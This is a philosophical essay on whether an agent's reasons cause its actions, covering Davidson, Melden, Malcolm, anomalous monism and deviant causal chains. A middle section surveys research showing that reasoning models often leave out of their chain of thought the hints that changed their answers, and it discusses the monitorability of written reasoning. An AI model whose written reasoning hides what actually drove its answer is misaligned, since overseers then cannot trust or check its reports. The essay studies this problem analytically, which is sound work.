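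The philosopher A. I. Melden developed the argument in *Free Action* (1961), using the example of a driver who signals a turn by raising his arm. Melden observed that whenever a person signals, we can also describe what he does in another way, here as raising his arm. Citing the driver's intention explains the movement by identifying it as a signal. For Melden, this explanation describes more fully what the driver did, rather than reporting an earlier event that set his arm moving. He challenged anyone who disagreed to name an event that occurs in all such cases and only in them.

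Peter Winch applied the argument to social life in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). Thunder existed before anyone had a concept of it, but nobody could have obeyed a command before people had the concepts of commanding and obeying. Winch concluded that those concepts connect a command to the act of obeying it, and that we would miss this connection if we searched for regularities like those of natural science.

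Georg Henrik von Wright's version, in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), concerns evidence. To establish that the driver intended to signal, we eventually have to rely on what he does. But to establish that he was signalling, and that his arm didn't just jerk upwards, we have to rely on his intention. We can't verify either one without the other, whereas we can check separately that there was a spark and that there was an explosion. Von Wright didn't deny that arms move because of what happens in nerves and muscles, and in a later lecture (1985) he described the bodily side of an action as an event in nature that presumably has causes in the nervous system. Melden, too, accepted that bodily movements have causes and that actions are often identical with bodily movements, but he denied that these causes also caused the actions. Davidson thought this was a contradiction. If the driver's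 signal is the movement of his arm, then whatever caused the movement caused the signal.

### Events and their descriptions

Davidson called the states that explain an action its primary reason. It consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do so. In a later essay, Davidson treated such a pair as the premises of an argument:

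- It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew.
- Adding sage will improve its taste.
- So adding sage is desirable, as far as that goes.

The cook can reach for the jar without first going through this argument, as long as he has attitudes from which he could have reasoned this way if he had been aware of them and had the time. Davidson therefore agreed with his opponents that a reason is logically related to the action it explains, but he denied that this prevents the reason from being a cause.

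His reply to the logical connection argument is that causal relations hold between events, however they are described, whereas logical relations hold between descriptions. If a short circuit caused a fire, we can call the short circuit "the cause of the fire". The sentence "The cause of the fire caused the fire" then looks like a truth of logic, but the short circuit still caused the fire. The first premise is therefore ambiguous. If it means that a cause and its effect must be two distinct events, it is plausible, but a conceptual link between a desire and an action doesn't show that they are one event. If it means that no description of a cause may be logically connected with any description of its effect, it is false of every cause.

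The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because "I wanted to turn on the light" doesn't entail "I turned on the light". Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, explains that a man could have the desire even if he had never turned on a light, and could satisfy it with either hand or by pushing the switch with a pole. His desire is for an action of a certain kind, not for the particular event that later occurs, so it can exist before that event and help bring it about. The entailment also fails in the other direction because, as Lepore and Ludwig point out, many different primary reasons could have led to the same action.

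A defender of the argument might reply that the logical link is part of what a desire is. If a man knows how to turn on the light, has nothing against doing so and still sits in the dark, we doubt that he wants it on. Davidson considered the extreme version of this idea, in which wanting something just means being disposed to do whatever one thinks will achieve it. A desire would then explain an action much as solubility explains why sugar dissolves in water. Even that explanation has some content, because the sugar might have dissolved for another reason. But Davidson thought that desires explain more than solubility does, because we don't define them by a single test and can also see them in a person's feelings and other actions.

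The distinction between events and descriptions doesn't answer von Wright's version of the argument, because his version is about how we find out what someone intended. But we can know of a cause mainly through its effects, as geologists may know of an ancient meteorite only from its crater. Often there is also separate evidence of the intention. The driver may have told his passenger a mile back that he would be turning left. Von Wright was right that an interpreter works out what a man is doing and what he intends together. This is another case of holism about evidence, and it doesn't settle what made the arm go up.

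### What "because" adds

The distinction between events and their descriptions shows only that reasons could be causes. Davidson's argument that they are causes depends on cases such as the lonely woman's. Suppose Melden's driver, as he approaches his turn, sees a friend on the pavement and raises his arm to greet her. He knows he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, so he has a reason to signal, but that isn't why he raises his arm.

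Melden explained the driver's action by its circumstances. The man is driving, a turn is coming, he knows the rule, and he raises his arm. Davidson replied that this may explain why the movement counts as a signal, but not why the man made it. All of this would also be true of a driver who raised his arm to greet a friend. In Davidson's words, "He had a reason to raise his arm", but nothing has shown that it was *the* reason he raised it. To say that he acted because he had this reason, and not just that he had it and acted, we need a connection between the reason and the action. Davidson proposed causation.

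Davidson presented his causal account as the best explanation available, not as a proof, so an opponent can look for another. The opponent might add more context. If the driver smiled, looked towards the pavement and lowered his arm once he had passed his friend, he was probably greeting her. But these details are evidence of which reason he acted on, and they don't explain what acting on it consists in. The opponent might instead say that the driver would have kept his arm down if his friend hadn't been there. That is a better answer, but people look for this kind of dependence when they want to find a cause, so it gives Davidson most of what he wanted.

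A more sceptical opponent can deny that people ever act on one reason to the complete exclusion of another, since perhaps the television programme always contributes a little. This may be true of many ordinary decisions, but Davidson can allow for mixed motives. If the programme contributed a little and the loneliness a lot, the contents of the two desires still don't reveal that difference. The sceptic would have to deny that the difference exists, even in a case where the woman would have turned the set on with nothing worth watching. Most philosophers have sided with Davidson, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* says that people now often regard his view as obvious. It still has rivals, though. *Reasons for Action* (2011), for example, gives a different account of how an agent's own reasons explain an action, which it describes as minimal and formal.

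Wittgenstein's followers also objected that causal explanations rely on laws, while explanations by reasons don't. Davidson agreed that no strict law connects reasons with actions. But someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. If there is a law behind a particular case of causation, it may describe the events in different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Davidson thought that the laws behind human action might likewise be neurological, chemical or physical, an idea he later developed into anomalous monism.

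### The climber

Davidson's theory suggests defining an intentional action as one caused by a desire and a belief that make it reasonable. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson argued that this isn't enough.

In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone, intending to kill him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman's attempt caused the death, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would. The gunman had reasoned that pulling the trigger would send a bullet into the victim's body, not that it would stampede pigs. Armstrong's requirement seems sensible for what happens after the agent has acted.

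Davidson thought that a similar problem within the agent could not be solved. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, and they would have made loosening it reasonable if he had done it on purpose, but he didn't. Philosophers call such a path from reasons to behaviour a deviant causal chain.

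Davidson pointed out that the problem occurs twice if we also require the desire and belief to make the climber *want* to loosen his hold, and this second want to cause the movement. The desire and belief could produce the second want in some freakish way, and the second want could unnerve him just as the first one did. It is true that his attitudes must cause the action through a course of practical reasoning, but a definition would still have to say how the steps of that reasoning cause one another when they do so as reasoning and not as a series of shocks. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling this out. He concluded that causation by the right states is necessary for acting on a reason, but that nobody could say in full what else is required.

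Hunter asks why Davidson didn't give a simpler answer. He argues that Davidson, like Elizabeth Anscombe, believed that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and may know it without observing herself. The climber has no such knowledge. At best he notices his fingers slipping, as his companion might. Hunter offers two possible explanations. Davidson may have thought that awareness of an action couldn't show which of several reasons the agent did it for. Or he may have taken the awareness to be identical with the action, so that the agent's reasons would have to cause both, and he would still have to say what the right kind of causation is. On either explanation, it remains hard to say how reasons have to cause an action.

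Interpretation alone is even less likely to reveal the difference between the climber and a murderer. Both men would have the relevant desire and belief, and their hands would open at the same moment. An observer would need to know whether the climber was trembling, whether he tried to tighten his grip again, and what he said afterwards.

### Hints and written reasoning

Davidson allowed that people can be wrong about their own motives. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which wish made him do it. He will naturally prefer the more flattering account, which does state a reason he had. The other motive's contribution is often hard to determine in people, because nobody can repeat the same situation without that motive. Researchers can come close to doing this with a language model by giving it the same question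 with and without a particular influence.

Many language models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models, a more recent kind, with reinforcement learning that rewards successful answers, and these models often write at great length. A reader may take the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually used. Those mechanisms are hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in behaviour.

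The most common test uses a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask the question again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C. This time the model writes several paragraphs of argument about the subject and answers C. Nothing else in the prompt has changed, so unless the switch is random variation, the hint caused it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

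In 2023, Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an influential early study of whether models' explanations give the real reasons for their answers. In one experiment, they put worked examples before the question and reordered the options so that the correct answer to every example was A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then became more likely to answer A. Across 13 tasks, biasing the prompts in ways like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers with plausible arguments and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

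Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion reported in the prompt, the answer placed in the question's metadata, and the answer described as information obtained through unauthorised access. They then took the cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer and measured how often its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

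The calculation has to allow for chance, because a model may change its answer to a question even without a hint. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and its first answer is never the option that the hint will suggest. When the researchers add the hints, it switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to one of the other two options on 10. If random changes favour no option, about 5 of the 40 switches to the hinted option would have happened anyway, so the hints account for about 35. If the model mentions the hint in 14 of the 40, its score is 14/35, or 40%, rather than 14/40, or 35%. Chen and colleagues adjusted their scores in roughly this way.

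They also trained a model on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and training rewarded that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The omission therefore can't be due to the hint having only a slight or occasional influence.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested whether models could describe how a cue had influenced their answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Chen and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%, which shows how much a score can depend on the choice of cues, questions and standards for what counts as a description. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training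 with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes those responses less faithful. They stress that describing a cue is only one aspect of faithfulness. Both sets of figures come from models available by early 2025 and are not a safe guide to the rate in later ones.

### What an omitted hint shows

The paragraphs in favour of C may give a good reason for answering C, and may even be correct if the hint was right. But they don't explain why the model answered C and not B, because without the hint it wrote an argument for B. If the researchers move the hint to D and the model writes an argument for D, it is hard to maintain that the arguments determine the answers. The model's text and its answer have the logical relation that Davidson's opponents thought was enough for an explanation by reasons, but that relation does not fully explain the answer.

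Researchers can establish this without a map of the network by varying the prompt and comparing the outputs. This evidence is causal, but it concerns how inputs affect outputs. It also requires very little interpretation, since the researchers have to understand the English words in the chain of thought but needn't decide whether the model has beliefs or desires.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) identifies a weakness in the test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a friend says "Umbrella?" to the woman from the earlier example, and she checks the forecast, sees that rain is likely and takes the umbrella. If she later says she took it because rain was forecast, she has left out her friend's remark but hasn't given a false reason. Similarly, a hint may lead a model to examine option C more carefully, and the reasoning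 it then writes about C may produce the answer. Its account would leave out the hint without being false.

A model can also mention a hint it didn't use. It might write that the professor favours C, then solve the problem independently and get C. For this reason, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* counts only examples in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and uses another language model rather than a keyword search to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Even when a model switches and mentions the hint, the rest of its written reasoning may be inaccurate.

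Researchers have to change the written argument to find out whether it contributes anything. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. Suppose researchers change the step "12 × 4 = 48" to "12 × 4 = 46". If the model carries the error through to its answer, it was using the step. If it still gives the original answer, it may have already settled on it, or it may have silently corrected the mistake. Removing the text altogether helps to distinguish these possibilities. If the answer stays the same when the model has written nothing, the text wasn't needed, however well it supports the answer.

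METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it fails the hint test. A model can use the hint "the answer is C" without any work, so it has little need to write anything down. When METR used clues that were hard to exploit without working through them, the models nearly always did that work in their written reasoning. This suggests that reading chains of thought can help catch complicated plans, but is less likely to reveal simple influences, such as a wish to agree with the user, which a model can follow without writing anything down.

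Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Each chain of thought could look sound by itself, but something other than the rivers' lengths, perhaps a tendency to say "yes", must be affecting at least one of the answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely so.

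Work from 2026 draws distinctions that a single score can hide. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between a model's thinking text and the answer a user sees. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an overseer can keep track of a model from its written reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, and monitorability varies sharply between model families.

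Even a perfect hint test would leave a version of the climber's problem unsolved. The professor's opinion could change a model's answer in at least two ways. The model might treat the opinion as evidence, reasoning in effect that professors are usually right about such things, so the answer is probably C. Or the letter C in the prompt might simply make C a more likely output, whoever supposedly recommended it. The philosopher Sandis describes a similar difference in people. The smell of baking may move someone to go into a shop and buy a loaf, but the smell isn't her reason for buying it, whether or not she is aware of its effect.

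Researchers can also vary the prompt by attributing the hint to a professor in one version and to a notoriously bad student in another. If only the professor's opinion changes the answer, the model is responding to something about the source's reliability, as it should if the hint is working as evidence. But sensitivity to the right facts doesn't guarantee that a reason has worked as a reason. The climber's terror also depended on what he believed, since he would have stayed calm if he had thought that the rope was tied to a rock. To rule out a deviant route, researchers would have to look inside the network and check whether the steps between the hint and the answer mirror an inference.

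## A belief about life on Mars: the argument that no laws link thought to mechanism

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson tries to say, without using any mental concepts, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. One simple definition, using only sounds, is that he makes the sound "Yes" when somebody near him makes the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, speaks on purpose and means to answer the question, which are all mental conditions. Suppose we replace them with the condition that he grew up among English speakers. But each further repair brings in another mental condition. He could be rehearsing a play, so we have to add that he is sincere. He could have misheard "Mars" as "Mull", so we have to add that he noticed which word it was.

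Davidson thought that attempts to define beliefs in terms of behaviour fail for a systematic reason: a belief's effects depend on further mental states, which go on "without limit". Even if we found a behavioural definition that fitted every case, he wrote, nothing could reasonably persuade us that we had found it.

Davidson offered this only as a hint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* points out, a determined opponent can keep producing longer definitions and asking for counterexamples. Holism alone doesn't explain the failures either, because measurements of length also depend on one another, yet physics has exact laws about length. Davidson needed a reason why no exact law could connect beliefs with anything described in physical terms.

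### The argument from two standards

His reason is the incommensurability of mental and physical descriptions. The argument uses the notion of a predicate, a phrase that is true or false of things, such as "is green" or "believes that it will rain". It has four steps:

1. Anyone who ascribes beliefs and desires to a person must make him out to be largely rational, and must be ready to revise any ascription to keep him so.
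2. Physical descriptions don't have to meet this requirement.
3. A strict law can connect only predicates that are suited to each other, and predicates that answer to such different standards are not.
4. Therefore, no strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones.

In *Belief, Rationality, and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman illustrates the argument with an imaginary "cerebroscope", which describes anyone's brain states in as much detail as we like. Suppose that everyone tested so far who was in a certain brain state, @, believed that rhubarb is nourishing. The device then detects @ in a woman who refuses rhubarb, warns her children off it and argues at length that it is poisonous. On Davidson's view, we can't say that she believes rhubarb is nourishing, because hardly anything else about her would make sense if she did. But she is still in state @, because the device identifies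 brain states without having to interpret her. Jackman compares the correlation to one between rooks and small wooden towers. Even if every rook anyone had seen was a wooden tower, the rules of chess would allow the next to have a different shape.

A strict law has no exceptions and cannot be made more precise. The generalisation that water boils at 100°C fails on a mountain, but we can improve it by mentioning air pressure, and then improve it again in other physical terms. Davidson called generalisations homonomic if we can improve them in this way, without changing the vocabulary. The generalisation that frightened people have a fast pulse fails for people on certain drugs, and for someone calmly afraid that his pension will be too small. To make it exact, we would probably have to talk about hormones and nerves instead of fear. Davidson called a generalisation heteronomic if we can replace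 it with a precise law only by changing the vocabulary, and he supposed that most practical knowledge, and most science, is of this kind.

The argument rests on Davidson's claim that an interpretation is always unfinished. New evidence about the woman and her rhubarb may require us to revise what we said she believed last week, and we revise it in whatever way makes best sense of her as a whole. Davidson also accepted Quine's indeterminacy of translation, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even if several schemes of interpretation fit a speaker equally well, a law could still connect her physical state with whatever those schemes have in common.

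### Truth, length and grue

Davidson supports the argument with three analogies. The first treats the physical vocabulary as a language, L, that can express a certain amount of mathematics and describe its own syntax, meaning the signs in its sentences and their order. We can pick out any true sentence of L by its spelling. But the logician Alfred Tarski proved that if L is consistent, no syntactic description, however complicated, applies to all the true sentences of L and to no others. (The arithmetic machine's equations are too simple for the theorem to apply, so rules about shapes can separate the true ones from the false.) To talk about truth in L, we have to add a new predicate, "true in L". Davidson compares mental predicates to this one. We can pick out each particular decision in physical terms, but no physical predicate applies, as a matter of law, to all decisions and nothing else.

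He warns against straining the analogy, because Tarski had a proof and nothing in his own argument "deserves to be called a proof". He allows that some physical predicate may be true of exactly the events that are decisions. If there are finitely many decisions, for instance, a long list of times and places would pick them all out. But such a list is not a law, because it doesn't determine which events would have been decisions if things had gone differently.

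The analogy with length shows what it means for a standard to be part of a concept. Suppose we compare two rods by laying them side by side with one pair of ends level. Let *O(x, y)* mean that *x* sticks out beyond *y*, and *L(x, y)* that *x* is longer than *y*. We accept two principles:

*If L(x, y) and L(y, z), then L(x, z).*

*If O(x, y), then L(x, y).*

Since no rod can be both longer and shorter than another, these principles rule out three rods where *a* sticks out beyond *b*, *b* beyond *c*, and *c* beyond *a*. Someone who seemed to find three such rods could give up the first principle, but then she couldn't assign lengths to things at all. If she gave up the test instead, it would be unclear what she had meant by "longer". Or she could conclude that one of the rods had stretched. Davidson thinks nothing forces her to make any one of these choices, because the principles together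 are part of our idea of a rigid object. Requirements of rationality are part of our idea of a believer in much the same way. For beliefs, though, he also claims that the content of an intentional state "derives from its place in the pattern", which amounts to content holism.

The third analogy uses a predicate invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. Every emerald observed before *t* is both green and grue. These observations give us reason to think that all emeralds are green, but not that all are grue, which would mean that the unobserved ones are blue. Goodman took this to show that "grue" is unsuitable for laws, but Davidson argues that it is unsuitable only when paired with predicates such as "emerald". He defines an "emerire" as something that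 is an emerald if someone examines it before *t*, and otherwise a sapphire. "All emerires are grue" follows from the laws that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, and Davidson sees no reason to deny that it is lawlike too. He suggests that mental and physical predicates are likewise each fit for generalisations, but not for strict laws that connect them.

### How an event without mental laws can be a cause

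The denial of strict laws seems to conflict with Davidson's claim that reasons are causes. He brings out the difficulty with three principles:

1. At least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
2. Where one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

A man sees a ship approaching, and the ship causes him to believe it is there. Someone's decisions and perceptions help sink the *Bismarck*. If these are cases of causation, and causation requires strict laws, it seems that some strict laws must mention beliefs and decisions.

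Davidson's solution again relies on the distinction between events and their descriptions. Events cause one another, but a law covers them only under certain descriptions. Suppose that a captain's decision, *m*, causes his arm to move, *p*. By the second principle, *m* and *p* have descriptions under which a strict law covers them. The law can't connect mental with physical descriptions. It can't be purely psychological either, because too many things that aren't mental affect the mind, such as a blow to the head. It must therefore be a physical law, so *m* has a physical description. Any event with a physical description is a physical event, so the captain's decision is a physical event.

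Token identity is the claim that each particular mental event that interacts with physical events is itself a physical event. It doesn't follow that decisions as a kind are identical to a kind of brain event. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 caused the destruction of Pompeii, but no law connects eruptions in general with the destruction of Pompeii. Davidson called his position anomalous monism. It is monism because mental events are physical events, and anomalous because they fall under no strict laws when we describe them as mental.

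He added that the mental supervenes on the physical: two events can't be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect, and a person can't change her mind without changing physically. This doesn't require a law for translating physical descriptions into mental ones. Davidson also counted physical facts outside the brain as relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Issues* describes his thought experiment about a creature that comes into existence from nothing, physically identical to a living person. He held that the creature would have no thoughts, since it had never acquired concepts.

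Anomalous monism accepts that thoughts are physical and that they cause things, but denies that a complete mechanistic description would automatically give us the intentional one. Davidson wrote that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world would not necessarily be able to predict or explain a single mental event as such. The climber who lets go of the rope illustrates one result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's position rules out any complete account of how a desire must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional, because such an account would yield a strict law leading from mental and physical conditions to behaviour.

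### The man who wanted his hat

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, had defended a more radical conclusion in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He imagines a neurophysiological theory that can explain and predict every human movement not caused by outside forces. Its laws have the form "whenever an organism of structure *S* is in state *q*, it will make movement *m*", and the theory doesn't mention purposes. Malcolm argues that if this theory were true, no explanation of a movement in terms of a person's purposes would be true.

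The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. To explain this by his purpose, we rely on the principle that if a man wants his hat back and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, he will climb unless something counts against it. He may be afraid of heights, for example, or think that someone will take the ladder away while he is on the roof. If nothing counted against climbing and he still stayed on the ground, we would conclude that he didn't really want his hat. Malcolm thinks this principle is true because of what "want" means. A neural law remains a matter of fact however many conditions we add, since no description of a neural state is connected in meaning with the raising of an arm.

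Malcolm concludes that no neural discovery could refute the principle about wanting, but that discoveries could show it never applies to anyone. If the man's neural states were sufficient for his movements, he would have gone up the ladder in exactly the same way even if he hadn't wanted his hat. His wanting it would then have had nothing to do with his climbing. Malcolm compares this to a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. We can't say the man opened it, because nothing he did contributed to the result.

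Malcolm concludes that if the neural theory were true, people would have no purposes, intentions or beliefs. Since asserting something is an intentional act, nobody could assert the theory. *The Conceivability of Mechanism* compares this with a man who asserts that he is unconscious. Other people can say that he is unconscious without absurdity, but nobody could consistently assert the neural theory. Malcolm doesn't claim that the theory contradicts itself, and he allows that there could have been a world of organisms for which it was true.

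The argument is weakest in moving from "his neural states were sufficient" to "he would have climbed anyway". If the man hadn't wanted his hat, his neural states might have been different too. Malcolm considers the reply that the intention is the neural state, and objects that nobody can explain how the *property* of having an intention could be the same as a neural property. That objection doesn't apply to token identity, which Davidson proposed two years later and which identifies events without identifying their properties. Supervenience also weakens the argument, because it implies that without the desire the man would have differed physically in some way. This removes the assumption that everything else would have stayed the same, though it doesn't guarantee that the difference would have kept him off the ladder.

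Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, addressed the general principle behind Malcolm's argument, that "the mechanistic displaces the purposive" (quoted in *Tropism and Equivocation*). Dennett accepted that mechanism was here to stay. According to *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, he tried to make the two kinds of explanation compatible by developing a systematic account of intentional explanation. On such an account, we can describe a system in terms of what it is sensible for it to do, given its information and aims, without denying that each movement has a mechanical cause.

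But if that is all intentional description requires, the requirement is too easy to meet. Dennett allows us to say that a thermostat closed the switch because it wanted the room at 65 degrees and perceived that the temperature was lower. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Probably no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and excludes the animal's others, but in all of them the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat fails the test because one mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

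By Bennett's test, the man on the ladder clearly has a purpose. Without the ladder he might have used a rake or asked a neighbour, and each would have involved different muscles and nerves. A list of neural causes could explain each of these movements, but it wouldn't by itself show that they were all ways of getting the hat. This is a good reason to keep intentional explanations even if Malcolm's imagined theory is true, but it doesn't establish Davidson's further claim that the desire is a cause.

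### How rational a believer has to be

Davidson's argument depends on a rationality requirement, and Jackman argues that Davidson shifts between two versions of it. The robust version requires people to draw all the consequences of their beliefs, avoid every inconsistency and believe only what their evidence supports. A physical theory may never capture all that, but real people constantly fall short of it. If the cerebroscope detects @ in a man whose belief that rhubarb is nourishing would conflict with some obscure consequence of his views on plant chemistry, the conflict is hardly a reason to say he doesn't believe it. So our ascriptions of belief don't depend on robust rationality as closely as the argument requires.

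The minimal version requires only the inferences that anything with a mind is always disposed to make. Ascriptions must respect these, but a functionalist can build them into a description of how physical states interact. Brian Loar proposed fifteen such constraints. One is that a person who believes *not (p or q)* doesn't believe *p* and doesn't believe *q*. The physical state that realises the first belief would exclude the states that realise the others. A cerebroscope designed to recognise such patterns could never ascribe a belief that broke the minimal rules. Loar also doubted that the belief that rhubarb is nourishing has the same neural state reserved for it in everybody, but he doubted this because he thought different physical states could play the same role in different people, which has nothing to do with rationality.

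Davidson could take an intermediate position. Charity requires only that a person's thought be mostly rational, and that requirement could be strict enough to guide an interpretation as a whole without determining each ascription. The man with the obscure inconsistency could keep his belief, while the woman who argues that rhubarb is poisonous could not. Davidson would then have to answer Jackman's challenge by explaining why functional patterns couldn't also capture "mostly rational", and his published argument doesn't settle that.

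John McDowell defends Davidson by insisting on the robust standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that making sense of someone can require us to correct our own idea of what is rational, so no list of principles could capture what is rational, and no law could be built on such a list. But when we come to understand a puzzling person, we have usually just learned something new about her. And because people often fail to think what they ought to, a law might still settle what a person will think even if no list of principles settles what she ought to think.

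The philosopher Jaegwon Kim reconstructed the argument without relying on so high an ideal. Someone who believes that today is Sunday, and that the shop is shut if today is Sunday, will also believe that the shop is shut. Kim takes simple connections like this one to be necessary, whereas physical laws could have been different. If strict laws matched each of these beliefs with a brain state, we could derive the connection between the beliefs from a physical law about the brain states. A necessary truth would then depend on a law that could have been different. Kim concludes that there can't be strict matching laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this argument as promising once we allow exceptions to the rational principle, as Davidson would have insisted. It also raises doubts about whether contingent laws justify substituting brain states for beliefs in necessary truths,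 and leaves the matter open.

### Predictions that don't assume good sense

Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that we have to assume people are rational to ascribe mental states to them or predict what they will do. We can predict that the moon will look larger to a stranger when it is near the horizon, though nobody knows whether any reasoning lies behind the illusion, let alone good reasoning. If a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, we can predict that he will fall for the next one. We base both predictions on regularities, without assuming that the person is rational.

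Their main target is Dennett, but they also accuse Davidson of begging the question. His argument against laws about mental states assumes that the principle of charity is part of what it is to have such states, and an opponent who believes in those laws won't accept an argument that starts there. Davidson's defenders can reply that we recognise the chess player's blunder only because most of his other moves show that he knows the rules and is trying to win. If nearly everything he did could be irrational, too many interpretations would fit his conduct for us to choose among them. An atomist can accept this as a point about how we find out what the player believes, and still hold that causes outside his head determine what his beliefs are about.

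The dispute therefore depends on whether content holism is true. Davidson's requirement governs every ascription if a belief's content depends on its place in a largely rational pattern, but it is at most a useful method if each belief can have its content independently. Incommensurability can't separately support content holism, because the argument for incommensurability already assumes something close to holism.

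Fodor and Lepore add that laws about mental states would hold only if other things are equal. That makes Davidson's conclusion less remarkable, because the same is true of laws in most sciences. Yalowitz (1998), in *Causation in the Argument for Anomalous Monism*, agrees with Fodor that all generalisations outside basic physics have exceptions. In some later writings, Davidson says that strict laws can't contain concepts defined by causes and effects, and mental concepts are of this sort. The concept of an igneous rock is also of this sort, because it means a rock that formed from molten material. If this is why there are no strict laws about beliefs, then rationality has little to do with their absence, and beliefs are no more separate from physics than igneous rocks are.

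### The green pears

Davidson's critics most often object that anomalous monism gives mental properties no causal role. Ted Honderich illustrated this in 1982 with green French pears on a grocer's scale, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts. The scale reads one pound because of the pears' weight, and their colour and nationality make no difference. Kim put the objection more abstractly. Suppose an event has a mental property *M* and a physical property *P*, and only *P* connects the event to its effect by a strict law. It then seems that the event would have had the same effect without *M*.

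In "Thinking Causes", Davidson replied that the question makes no sense, because causation relates one event to another and there is no further fact about which of the first event's properties was responsible for the effect. Many philosophers find this implausible, since it seems sensible to ask whether the pears move the scale because they are heavy or because they are green.

Supervenience provides a better answer, though only a partial one. Red pears could weigh exactly the same as green ones, but the captain couldn't have made a different decision without being in a different physical state. His decision's mental properties are therefore tied to the physical facts more closely than the pears' colour is to their weight. Whether this makes those properties causes, or just reliable signs of the causes, depends on which of the many proposed versions of supervenience one accepts.

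The objection also affects Davidson's example of the lonely woman who turns on the television. Because her loneliness and her wish to see the programme are different states, he can still say that her loneliness caused her to turn it on and her wish didn't. But it is harder for him to say that her loneliness caused her to act *because* it was a desire for company, which is what people normally mean when they give it as her reason.

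### Two vocabularies in one language

Davidson's talk of incommensurability is surprising, because in 1974 he argued against the idea that people could have conceptual schemes so different that nobody could translate between them. The philosopher Robert Solomon asked in the same year how this could be consistent with a gulf between mental and physical descriptions. Davidson answered, in a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that he had been talking about whole languages, whereas mental and physical vocabularies are parts of one language. Physicists need the mental vocabulary to understand one another, even though nobody can reduce it to the physical one.

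Manuel de Pinedo objects that to identify a mental event with a physical one, we would have to stand outside both vocabularies, the kind of viewpoint Davidson said nobody could have. But we make such identifications all the time. A reporter needs only a language that contains both descriptions to say that the most newsworthy event of the day was the collapse of a bridge, even though no law connects what is newsworthy with what happens to bridges.

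Davidson's incommensurability still leaves room for rough regularities, so either kind of description can be evidence for the other. As Davidson himself points out, the analogy with "grue" fails here. If we know what time it is, the grue emeralds give us no reason to expect the next one to be grue. But if the cerebroscope detects @ in a woman who has never mentioned rhubarb, the earlier subjects give us some reason to think she believes rhubarb is nourishing. If she then calls it poisonous, we have to weigh the reading against what she says and does.

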